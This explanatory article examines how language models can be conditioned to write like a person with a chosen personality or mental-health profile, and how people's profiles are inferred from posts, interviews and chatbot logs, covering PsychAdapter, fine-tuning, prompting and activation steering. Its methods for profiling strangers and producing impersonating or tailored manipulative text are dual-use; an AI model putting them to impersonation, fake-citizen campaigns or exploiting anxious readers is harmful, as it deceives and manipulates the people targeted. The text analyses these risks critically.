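# Misuse of text generated to fit a psychological profile: simulation, impersonation and tailored persuasion

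## What the misuse is and the terms needed to follow it

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write like a person with a given personality, mood or mental-health condition. It can also tailor messages to a reader with those traits. Both abilities have ordinary uses, but people can also abuse them, for instance to impersonate someone, to fill a public debate with comments from invented citizens, or to exploit a particular reader's vulnerability. The two abilities are easy to confuse because both start from a psychological profile, so an invented example will help distinguish them.

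Take Mara, who is not a real person. Compared with other adults she is quiet, worries a lot and keeps her affairs in order. A psychologist might put this as three numbers: extraversion −1.5, neuroticism +1.7, conscientiousness +1.0. A model set to sound like Mara might produce this:

> I took the library book back early. I'd checked the date three times and it was fine, it's always fine, but I couldn't settle until it was in the box. Then I went straight home before it got busy.

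A library that wanted to appeal to Mara might send her this:

> You can return books at any hour through the box by the side door. There's no need to queue or speak to anyone, and we email a receipt so you know the book has arrived.

In the diary entry, Mara's scores are the *writer profile*, which is the traits, mood or condition that the writer of a text is meant to seem to have. Text from a model set to match a writer profile is *trait-conditioned text*. In the library's notice, the same scores are the *reader profile*, which is the traits, mood or condition of the person the text is meant to influence. The notice is a *tailored message*. The library could write a *generic message* on the same subject, such as "Please return your books on time", without knowing anything about her.

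The notice is calm, unlike the diary entry, and sounds nothing like Mara. Even if a panel of psychologists recognised a worried introvert in the diary entry every time, that would not show whether the notice gets books back sooner. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists similarity and mirroring among the things that build trust, so a message in Mara's own voice might persuade her, but that claim needs its own evidence.

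### The Big Five and trait scores

Mara's numbers are scores on the *Big Five*, the standard five-trait description of personality. Openness covers curiosity and an interest in art and ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and reliability. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxious or sad, or to have changeable moods. Psychologists arrived at these five largely by studying which descriptions go together. For example, people who call someone hard-working also tend to call that person well prepared. Each trait is a continuous scale, so "introvert" is shorthand for someone toward the low end of extraversion.

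The scores usually come from a questionnaire. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) presents one with 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, which people answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For half of each trait's statements, agreeing lowers the score. "Tends to be quiet" counts against extraversion, so an answer of 4 is scored as a 2. This balance cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with everything.

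Suppose Mara's twelve extraversion answers average 2.0 after that reversal. The figure means little until someone compares it with other people's. In Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 people the average was 3.23 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average, was 0.80. Her *trait score* is her distance from the average in units of that spread:

$$\frac{2.00 - 3.23}{0.80} \approx -1.5$$

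A person's score depends on the comparison group. If Mara's neuroticism answers average 4.58, she scores +1.7 against the internet sample but +2.2 against Soto and John's student sample, because the students described themselves as somewhat calmer and varied less. The scale also has a ceiling, so a person who gives the most extraverted answer to all twelve statements scores only +2.2 against the internet sample. Researchers who demonstrate trait-conditioned text often set the model to +3. They use a different scale, with scores that software estimates from people's posts, but their sample texts are still better read as examples of extremes than of ordinary introverts or worriers.

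Such a profile is fairly reliable by the standards of psychological measurement. When 110 students retook the questionnaire after eight weeks, their old and new scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). When 184 students each had a friend, partner or other acquaintance describe them, that description correlated with the student's own at 0.56 on average. Agreement was highest for extraversion and lowest for openness. So even someone who knows Mara well would get part of her profile wrong.

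None of the five traits is an illness. Soto and John renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds clinical in everyday speech. It is even more important not to read a score for depressive language as a diagnosis. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, point out that the diagnosis of depression rests on a face-to-face consultation with a psychiatrist. A language score comes from a program that compares the words in a text with the words that people with depressive symptoms tend to use. Someone can use those words because of a bereavement or a bad week, or because they are quoting a song.

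The words are also not specific to depression. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022) describes a model trained on the tweets and depression questionnaires of about a thousand people. The model explained 2.5% of the differences in depressive symptoms and predicted social anxiety and generalised anxiety at least as well. Other material gives better results. Zhang and colleagues calculated an average correlation of about 0.6 across 15 models checked against a clinician's diagnosis or a standard questionnaire. Models that accurate can help with screening but are still wrong about many individuals.

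The errors also differ by race. A 2024 study found that models estimated depression severity from Facebook posts relatively well for white people but worse for Black people, even when trained only on Black people's language, according to HealthDay's *AI Model Can Predict Depression Severity From White People's Facebook Posts*. Sunny Rai, the study's lead author, said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2024) that such models cannot diagnose mental disorders. When a model generates text with a high depression score, the score describes only the wording, because there is no patient.

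### How a model writes to a profile

A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word). Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_{j} p(w_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

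Here $w_j$ is the word at position $j$, and everything to the right of the bar is the information the model uses to predict it. A profile adds to that information and so changes the word's probability. After "On Friday nights I like to", the word "read" might have a probability of 5% by default and 20% once the model is also given Mara's extraversion score (the figures are invented). A user can describe the profile in plain words. Developers can also feed in the scores themselves. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a small set of parameters to existing models. Either way, the profile shifts many small word choices, and the process works whether or not Mara exists or has agreed to be imitated.

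Most people who develop these methods intend them to be useful. Stanford HAI's *Today's AI Talks Like “Nobody.” New Research Gives It Real Personality* (2026) describes simulated patients with a chosen pattern of symptoms, on whom crisis-line workers could practise without putting a real caller at risk. Vu and colleagues add simulated customers for training service staff, and research tools for studying how personality shows in language. Those uses all need a writer profile, while others, such as health leaflets that match the reader's age and reading level, need a reader profile. Johannes Eichstaedt, a psychologist who helped lead the PsychAdapter work, told Stanford HAI that the same tool could serve influence operations (organised, usually covert campaigns to sway a public) and *microtargeting* (sending people different messages based on data about each of them).

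### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and impersonation

If the same method trains counsellors and runs covert campaigns, the method alone cannot define misuse. El-Sayed and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind, offer a way to separate use from misuse. They define *persuasion* as any influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist, unlike coercion, and divide it into two forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

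The Oxford researcher Felix Simon uses "persuasion" only for the rational kind in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). The wider sense, which includes manipulation, is more useful here because many real messages mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. Their definitions of AI outputs depend on a text's likely effect on the reader, so people can apply them without settling whether a model can intend anything.

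*Deception* is manipulation that plants a false belief. Not all manipulation is deceptive. For example, a message could use only true statements to exploit Mara's anxiety, dwelling on a real but tiny risk late at night so that she acts to make the feeling stop. *Impersonation* is deception about who is speaking, in which someone passes off a text as the work of a particular real person. Inventing an author who doesn't exist is closely related. El-Sayed and colleagues place impersonation under "misrepresentation of identity", together with cases in which a model presents itself as human.

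Of six mechanisms of AI persuasion, they surprisingly rank personalisation lowest for risk of harm, and deception and manipulative strategies highest. They reason that fitting an argument to its reader can be part of arguing well. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, has particular reasons to take a break, and a good adviser would mention them. Harm arises when personalisation makes a manipulative technique work better, as when a sender aims frightening messages at anxious people. This seems right, but they rank only *process harm*, the damage to a person's own decision-making. *Outcome harm*, meaning bad results, can follow even from rational persuasion. Someone may give good reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to part of it.

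The hard cases combine honest content with a false source. Suppose a campaigner wants the library to open on Sundays and has a model write a letter to the local paper from an invented nurse who works Monday to Saturday. The attendance figures in the letter are accurate and the argument is sound.

Most readers will give the letter some weight because they think a nurse with one free day wrote it, a false belief that they have no practical way to check. The false signature does not matter to a reader who weighs only the figures, which can be checked, because a made-up author does not make a good argument worse. Fifty such letters would also mislead the council about how many residents care. The argument is rational persuasion but the signature is deception, so the letter is manipulative to the extent that its influence depends on the signature. A pen name that everyone knows to be a pen name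 would not raise this problem. Nor would a real nurse who had a model draft her letter and then signed it, though some readers might still want to know that a model had helped.

### Four conditions for harm

For a psychological profile to add to the harm that a message does, four things have to happen.

Someone misusing this kind of text has to obtain a roughly accurate profile. For impersonation, this is the profile of the person they want to imitate, perhaps drawn from that person's public posts, and for a tailored message it is the reader's profile.

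A forged message from Mara then has to sound like her to people who know her, which is harder than sounding like some worried introvert. A tailored message has to contain something that matters to a reader like her, and a model can get the traits right and still leave that out.

The text also has to reach its target, and the target has to read it. Simon thinks this is the difficult part of persuasion by AI, and that making the text persuasive is comparatively easy.

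Finally, the text has to have more effect than a generic one would. Accounts of the danger skip this condition most often, and it is awkward to test. If the library's notice beats "Please return your books on time", that may be because everybody likes an emailed receipt. To isolate the *matching effect*, the extra influence a message has because it fits the reader's profile, a researcher also needs a *mismatched message*, one tailored to a profile that the reader does not have. If Mara's notice works just as well on cheerful extraverts, fitting it to her profile added nothing. Generic messages can still do harm, as when a crude scam empties a bank account, but that harm does not come from using a profile.

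Because all four conditions have to hold, the losses multiply. In an invented example, a campaign sends tailored messages to 1,000 people. The profile is right for 60% of them, the text fits in 80% of those cases, and a tenth of the recipients read it, so 48 people read a message that suits them. If the matching effect wins over two more readers in every hundred than a generic message would, the campaign gains about one person. This calculation ignores any readers whom a badly matched message puts off, but it shows why an impressive result on one condition is little evidence of the overall danger. It also shows why small effects can matter to someone who can send a million messages for very little money, since the same rates would then yield about 960 people. A fraudster who spends a week on a single victim will probably have a better profile, and the victim is much more likely to read the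 message.

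## How a psychological profile is inferred from a person's words

Mara's trait scores came from a questionnaire, which she is unlikely to fill in for a fraudster. Anyone who wants her profile without asking her has to estimate it from data such as her posts, likes or conversations with a chatbot. Researchers have made such estimates for well over a decade. General-purpose language models have made the estimates far easier to produce, but it is less clear that they have made them more accurate.

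### Learning from people who took the test

The older method starts with people who have taken a personality questionnaire and shared records of their online activity. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) traces the field back to studies of Facebook likes, status updates and browsing histories. Much of the data came from MyPersonality, a Facebook app that gave users a real personality test, showed them their results and let them donate their profiles to research.

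A program then works out which words or likes go with which scores. In the simplest version the estimate is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{t} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots + b_kx_k$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the estimated trait score, each $x$ is how often the person uses a particular word (or a 1 or 0 for whether they liked a particular page), and each $b$ is a weight. The program picks the weights that bring its estimates closest to the questionnaire scores. For extraversion, "party" might get a small positive weight and "library" a small negative one. Researchers then test the weights on people left out of the calculation, because a formula with thousands of weights can fit the training group by chance. If the estimates are accurate for these people too, anyone who has the weights can score a stranger. Developers also use such scores as training labels for models that generate text to fit a profile.

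A well-known model of this type, trained on Facebook posts, produced scores that had an average correlation of 0.37 with users' own questionnaire results. That is useful for research on large groups but weak for judging one person. If trait scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 places someone in the correct half of the population about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Soto and John's study, acquaintances' descriptions of people they knew reached a correlation of 0.56.

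### Estimates without special training

General language models removed the need to collect questionnaires first. In an early study, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave the older models BERT and GPT-2 a person's description of their own personality, followed by test items with a gap, such as "I am … the life of the party". They counted the most probable of five words, from "never" to "always", as the model's answer. The resulting scores correlated with the person's own scores at up to 0.48, although personality is unusually easy to infer from text in which people describe it directly.

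In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 MyPersonality users and asked them to rate the writer from 1 to 5 on each trait, without showing them any examples of posts with known scores. The ratings correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.37 for the specially trained model. The models reached much of that accuracy with just 20 updates, or roughly 340 words. Someone with a chatbot account and a page of Mara's posts can therefore infer her traits nearly as accurately as a research group with a large dataset once could.

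Later studies varied the text and the model. Marengo and colleagues used two years of posts from Italian Facebook users. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot held 20 short conversations with each participant, and a second model scored the transcripts. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews averaging almost 3,000 words, and compared a model without special training with one trained on the participants' scores.

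| Study | People and text | Model | Correlation with questionnaire, weakest to strongest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | 1,000 Facebook users, 200 posts each | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, untrained | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 Italian Facebook users, two years of posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined, untrained | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 33 people, guided chats | Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 0.38 to 0.58 |
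| Zhu and colleagues | 518 people, interviews | GPT-5 mini, untrained | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 100 of the same people, kept for testing | GPT-4.1 mini, trained on the other interviews | −0.14 to 0.72 |

The guided chats probably did well because the chatbot could ask for the information it needed, which a program limited to old posts cannot do. For example, it asked whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, which is close to a questionnaire item. But the sample was only 33 people, so the measured correlation of 0.46 for openness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.69.

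The 0.72 in the last row is for conscientiousness, and I would not expect it to carry over to strangers.

The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, students and other adults, which used different interview questions. If these groups also differ in average conscientiousness, a model can score well partly by recognising which group a person belongs to, which doesn't help it tell two firefighters apart. The results were also unstable. Two training runs with identical settings gave 0.39 and 0.17 for extraversion. Still, training does seem to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which examines written answers to open-ended questions, also reports that untrained models did worst.

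*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), is more optimistic about untrained models. They had seven commercial models score people's streams of thought and daily video diaries, and found that the average across models agreed best with the questionnaires. They describe this agreement as comparable to, or better than, the usual agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by those who know them. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the sample was just over 160 people, and the study did not itself test the models against friends or family. Spontaneous thoughts may simply reveal more than answers to an interviewer, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but they are also harder for a stranger to obtain.

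Chatbot histories are a newer source. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a model on real ChatGPT conversations. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that 668 American and British users shared more than 62,000 chats, and that the model reached up to 60% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many categories the model had to choose from. If it only sorted people into the upper or lower half of a trait, 60% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31, no better than that obtained from Facebook posts.

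Chats also reveal basic personal facts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compares ChatGPT logs with Google and YouTube histories for 212 people in India. The chat logs were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while the Google and YouTube histories were better for gender, religion and income. An outsider cannot normally read someone's chats, but the company that runs the chatbot can, and so can anyone who gets into the account.

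### Where the estimates go wrong

The two models' ratings in Marengo and colleagues' study matched each other much more closely than they matched people's questionnaire scores. When the researchers averaged the ratings over both years of posts, the correlation between the models ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a profile is right, because both may make the same error from the same posts. Consistent ratings from one model are no better evidence. When the researchers repeated each request ten times, Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings barely changed and GPT-4o's varied more, but Gemini's matched the questionnaires no better overall.

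Part of the gap comes from the questionnaire, which had only two items per trait. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability (1 would mean no random error). For extraversion that gives

$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.70}} \approx 0.27$$

and the corrected figures for all five traits run from 0.18 to 0.31. These are the better guide to how well the models estimated the traits themselves, and they are still low.

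Personality is harder to infer from short texts, and a model might miss that a writer is introverted or neurotic. In *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023) asked 155 Czech people to write four letters of about 200 words each: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, tended to rate the writers as more outgoing and emotionally stable than they rated themselves in questionnaires. Of 168 letters by people low in extraversion, it rated at most 8% as low. Of 200 letters by people high in neuroticism, it rated between 6% and 31% as high, depending on how the researchers worded the request. Its neuroticism and openness scores did not correlate significantly with the questionnaire scores for any type of letter.

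Newer models may well do better on Czech letters. It is also hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the language. Marengo and colleagues' Italian results are weaker than Peters and Matz's, but Marengo's team used a much shorter questionnaire and also adjusted for age and sex.

Models don't always flatter people either. Both of those studies found that models working from Facebook posts rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than the people rated themselves. A campaign that scores thousands of people can correct a constant error by subtracting the average, but a fraudster with one victim can't. Nor can the fraudster rely on the model's stated confidence to identify mistakes. Piastra and Catellani tested ChatGPT-4 on more than 2,400 student essays and the posts of nearly 300 X users, according to 360info, and Matšenas and colleagues report that the model's stated confidence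 in that test was a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Depression and mood

Models that estimate depression usually predict a person's score on a symptom questionnaire. One common questionnaire, the PHQ-8, has eight questions and is scored from 0 to 24, with 10 as the usual threshold for probable depression. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reports that the best earlier text-only models had an average error of 3.55 to 3.85 points on standard sets of interviews. An error of that size can turn a score of 7, below the threshold, into an estimate of almost 11.

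Those interviews were also designed to bring out symptoms. A stranger would more often have only everyday posts to work from. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) describes an attempt to sort social media users into four levels of depression severity. The best method, a classifier trained on summaries written by a language model, was right 58% of the time. A language model with no training for the task did significantly worse and often confused the order of the levels.

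People who talk to a chatbot about their mental health are much more exposed, largely because they say what is wrong, so someone with access to the conversation has little need for a subtle analysis of word choice. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) checks 21 personal attributes and counts those that a user disclosed and a model then inferred correctly. On average, users exposed about seven attributes per conversation. Exposure rates were around 95% for the user's score on a short distress questionnaire and for past or present mental-health conditions. The most distressed users were no more exposed than the others.

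Mood is harder to capture in a stored profile because it can change within hours. The University of Michigan says that the personality ratings in Wright and colleagues' study also predicted people's emotions and stress levels. These ratings help to identify someone who is often stressed, but to tell whether Mara is stressed tonight, a sender needs something she has written tonight, which often means being in conversation with her.

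### How inference error weakens a tailored message

Suppose each one-unit increase in true extraversion raises a reader's preference for an extraverted message by 0.29 units, a figure from Matz and colleagues' 2024 work on personality-matched messages. A sender who knew everyone's true score could use all of that difference, but one who has only inferred scores can use less, because some people with high inferred scores are not extraverted.

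Take 0.35 as an illustrative correlation between inferred and true scores. If both are in standard deviations from the average, people who differ by one unit in inferred extraversion differ by only 0.35 units in true extraversion, on average. The usable shift is therefore

$$0.29 \times 0.35 \approx 0.10$$

or about a third of the original. A correlation of 0.2 would leave 0.06, and one of 0.7 would leave 0.20.

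For an individual, an inference error can reverse the tailoring as well as weaken it. Mara's true extraversion is −1.5. If inferred and true scores correlate at 0.35 and both follow a bell curve, her inferred score would average about −0.5 but vary widely, with a 29% chance of landing above zero. The sender would then take her for an extravert and might send her the message she likes least.

The calculation assumes standardised scores and a linear effect, so that moving from −2 to −1 matters as much as moving from 0 to +1. It also assumes that errors in the inferred scores are unrelated to how people respond to the message, which could easily be false. Someone who scores as an introvert on a questionnaire but posts constantly about concerts may well like a lively concert advert. The program's error about that person's extraversion, measured against the questionnaire, would then be useful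 to the advertiser, and the usable shift would be larger than 0.10.

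## How a model is made to write like someone with a chosen profile

Suppose someone has Mara's trait scores, either from a questionnaire or from a program's guess. A model still has to turn those scores into sentences that a quiet, worried, orderly person might write. PsychAdapter, which Vu and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, does this with parameters added to a language model, called an *adapter*. It shows step by step how a score affects the model's choice of words.

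### Scoring a million posts

Vu and colleagues trained PsychAdapter on ordinary people's posts. They used 500,000 tweets chosen at random from an American collection covering 2009 to 2014, and 681,288 blog posts that 19,320 bloggers had written by August 2004. They removed entries of fewer than five words and kept about the first 30 words of each blog post, so the model learned only from short texts.

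These posts had no personality scores, so the team scored each one with an older type of word-based program, trained on writing by people who had taken a personality questionnaire. The program measures how much a text draws on each of 2,000 topics found in Facebook posts. The team used similar programs to estimate depression, life satisfaction and age.

Researchers designed the personality program to judge a person from everything that person had written, but Vu and colleagues applied it to single messages. Mara might tweet "great party last night" about the only party she went to all year, and the program would score the tweet as extraverted. The label describes the wording of one post and is weak evidence about its author. Such labels may be good enough to teach a model which wording goes with which score, but the model will also learn any mistaken associations in the personality program.

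### From five scores to the next word

The scores for each post form a vector, which is simply a list of numbers in a fixed order: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism. If Mara is average on the two traits that her profile leaves out, her vector is

$$\psi = (0,\ 1.0,\ -1.5,\ 0,\ 1.7)$$

PsychAdapter adds the vector to the earlier words as information for every prediction, so the probability of a whole text becomes

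$$p(\text{text} \mid \psi) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}, \psi)$$

During training, the model predicts each word of a real post in turn, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the author's actual word more probable. Two posts might both begin "Tonight I'm going to". If the one that continues "a party" has a high extraversion score and the one that continues "finish my book" has a low one, a model that uses the scores will predict better than one that ignores them. Across a million posts, the parameters come to reflect thousands of such associations. The user can then enter any scores, including combinations that no blogger in the training data had.

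Five numbers are very few for a network that passes lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers through many layers. PsychAdapter expands them by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix, with separate matrices at each layer $l$:

$$h_l = \psi \times W_l$$

Each number in the expanded list $h_l$ is a weighted sum of the trait scores. If the weights for the first number were 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.3 (invented figures), Mara's profile would give

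$$0(0.2) + 1.0(-0.1) - 1.5(0.4) + 0(0) + 1.7(0.3) = -0.19$$

and other sets of weights would give the rest of the list.

The expanded list acts as an invisible first word. When a layer processes a word, it uses information from the earlier ones. Each earlier word has a *key*, which helps determine how much weight it gets, and a *value*, which is the information it contributes. PsychAdapter calculates the invisible word's key and value from the profile, so the profile can influence every later word much as the opening words of a sentence do.

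For Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 18 layers, keys and values of 256 numbers each and about two billion parameters, Vu and colleagues report that this adds 55,296 parameters. The figure doesn't quite fit their description. Five traits and a matrix pair at every layer except the last, as they describe, would need only 43,520. The reported total fits six inputs and all 18 layers:

$$2 \times 18 \times 6 \times 256 = 55{,}296$$

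They don't name a sixth trait. The most likely explanation is a constant, a fixed number that many such matrix steps add to each output regardless of the scores. This would take up as many parameters as one more trait. The same count also gives their totals for the two other models they tested, 552,960 for GPT-2 Large and 393,216 for Llama 3 8B.

These matrices are also only a small part of what training changes. The team adjusted the rest of the network through LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains small matrices added beside them. With those included, training changed 0.39% of Gemma-2B's parameters, over a hundred times as many as the profile matrices contain. So the finished system has learned to write like the tweets and blogs as well as to follow a profile, and when it simulates introverts, the text tends to describe playing *The Sims* and repairing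 computers.

### What the raters could recognise

Given the opening "I like to", the adapter continued with "party and drink with my friends" at an extraversion score of +3 and "watch movies and read books" at −3. When it also received age as an input, it generated complaints about a brother and a father's music for a depressed young writer, and about illness and the neighbours' children for a depressed older one.

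To test whether such differences were reliable, Vu and colleagues generated five texts at −3, five at 0 and five at +3 on one trait, keeping the other traits at average. Two psychologists with doctorates saw the three groups in random order and tried to identify which was low, which was neutral and which was high, ten times for each trait. They averaged 87.3% correct on the Big Five, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. When every text began "I like to", they reached 91.0%, probably because hobbies reveal more about personality than remarks about the weather do. Two mental-health experts did the same task for depression and life satisfaction and scored 96.7%.

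This test was fairly easy because the raters had five texts for each judgement and could compare the three groups side by side. Someone who receives a single message from "Mara" can compare it only with their memories of the real Mara.

A second test used five levels: −3, −1.5, 0, +1.5 and +3. It involved too many texts for human raters, so the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other. With ten texts at each level, Claude identified the level correctly 73.0% of the time for Gemma-2B, 67.6% for Llama 3 8B and 74.4% for GPT-2 Large, against 20% by chance. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. Since the bigger and much more capable model did no better, the recognisable part of a trait probably lies mostly in simple choices of word and topic, which a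 weak model can make.

The drop from the first test to the second matters for anyone like Mara, whose extraversion of −1.5 is one of the intermediate levels. Most real people are even closer to average, and on a bell curve only about one value in 740 lies above +3.

Those scores also describe messages, not people. A message at +3 sounds more extraverted than nearly all other messages, but many sociable people occasionally write one. Hardly anyone writes every message that way, whereas a model set to +3 targets that level each time. Vu and colleagues suggest entering a person's questionnaire scores directly. This assumes that −1.5 on a questionnaire corresponds to −1.5 in a tweet, which they do not test.

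They also don't test a full profile like Mara's with human raters. Raters judged only one kind of combination, high or low depression or life satisfaction together with high or low age, and they identified it every time. The examples that mix personality traits, such as high extraversion with low agreeableness to suggest a domineering person, have no rater scores. No experiment tested whether readers took the texts for a real person's writing or whether the texts persuaded anybody. The 87.3% accuracy measures how often experts could tell which setting produced a group of texts, and a caricature of an extravert would easily pass that test.

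### Three other ways to set a personality

PsychAdapter has three main rivals, which differ in what the user supplies and in what happens inside the model.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait adjectives in the prompt | A description in words | Only the text that the model continues from | The result reflects the model's own idea of the trait, and the situation can outweigh it |
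| Fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of the trait | The model's parameters, until someone retrains or removes them | The model also learns the errors and biases in the examples |
| Activation steering | A direction calculated from contrasting texts | The numbers passing through the model as it writes | Other traits, and sometimes the content, change too |

Prompts can now set a model's personality more precisely than an instruction to "be outgoing" does. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) set personality at nine levels by combining 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". Of the 18 models they tested, larger ones and those trained to follow instructions answered personality questionnaires more consistently. More relevant to misuse, the chosen traits also carried over into social media posts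 that the models wrote.

Words are a coarser control than numbers, which is the usual complaint about prompting, but this may not matter much. *Profile-LLM* (2025) describes such prompts as fixed once written, with no way to tune the intensity continuously, and Vu and colleagues make the same case for using numbers. But nine levels is already finer than the five that Claude could only partly tell apart in PsychAdapter's output, and a difference between +1.5 and +1.6 is useless if it has no visible effect on the text. A better argument for PsychAdapter is that its portrayal of an introvert comes from wording at least indirectly linked to people who took a personality test, whereas a prompted model draws on everything it has absorbed about introverts, including advice columns and bad novels.

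Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem in *BIG5-CHAT*. Researchers often write prompts from the statements in a personality questionnaire, such as one about being the life of the party, and then give the model the same questionnaire. A high score may show only that the model can repeat what it was told. The paper instead uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples.

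They called their data human-grounded, but people did not write the dialogues. The team started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with trait scores and trained five models on them, one for each trait. Another model had already written a large stock of everyday conversations, and the team took 10,000 of these and generated new replies to them. To choose each word of a reply, a program added the trait model's preferences to those of a general model:

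$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{trait}}$$

Each $z$ is a list of scores, one for every possible next word, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the trait model gets. The team generated 100,000 short exchanges this way, half showing the high end of a trait and half the low end, and then fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on them.

Li and colleagues compared their trait models with GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to complete posts in a given personality. A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80.4% of the trait models' posts and 59.2% of GPT-4o-mini's, where chance is 50%. The gap is weaker evidence against prompting than it appears, because the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the trait models and so favoured text that resembled them.

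The classifier's accuracy is also suspicious. It got 93.8% of the labels right on posts it had not seen, usually from a single post. Programs that read a person's whole history of posts predict questionnaire scores far less accurately. Such high accuracy would make sense if another program had calculated the labels from the words of the posts, as happened with PsychAdapter's training data.

Fine-tuning beat prompting only slightly on the questionnaires. When prompted to be high or low on a trait, the larger Llama model averaged 5.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, it averaged 5.0 and 1.3. The more useful gain was that the fine-tuned models more closely reproduced the correlations among the five traits, which are somewhat correlated in people. However, each training example covered only one trait at two levels, so the data contains no one like Mara.

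### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the parameters. As a model reads and writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers run the model on texts that express a trait and texts that express its opposite, and take the average activations for each set. Half the difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, and a program adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

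$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the trait until the text becomes incoherent. Chen and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2025 with "persona vectors" for undesirable tendencies such as flattery. Researchers have since applied it to the Big Five, with results that at first seem to conflict.

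Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They calculated a direction for each trait from the answers and the model's activations. When the model had to pick five statements out of ten to describe itself, steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices toward introverted or extraverted statements. Steering changed the model's open-ended writing very little. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering toward introversion had no visible effect.

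Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) report much stronger results in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using GPT-5.1 to score the models' short answers to everyday dilemmas for personality. Steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone in 13 models.

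The two teams steered differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last word of the prompt. Blas and colleagues changed them at every word of the answer, searched for the best layer and strength, and found that steering less often weakened the effect. Their prompts also pushed in the same direction as the steering, while Frising and Balcells used prompts that pushed in the opposite direction.

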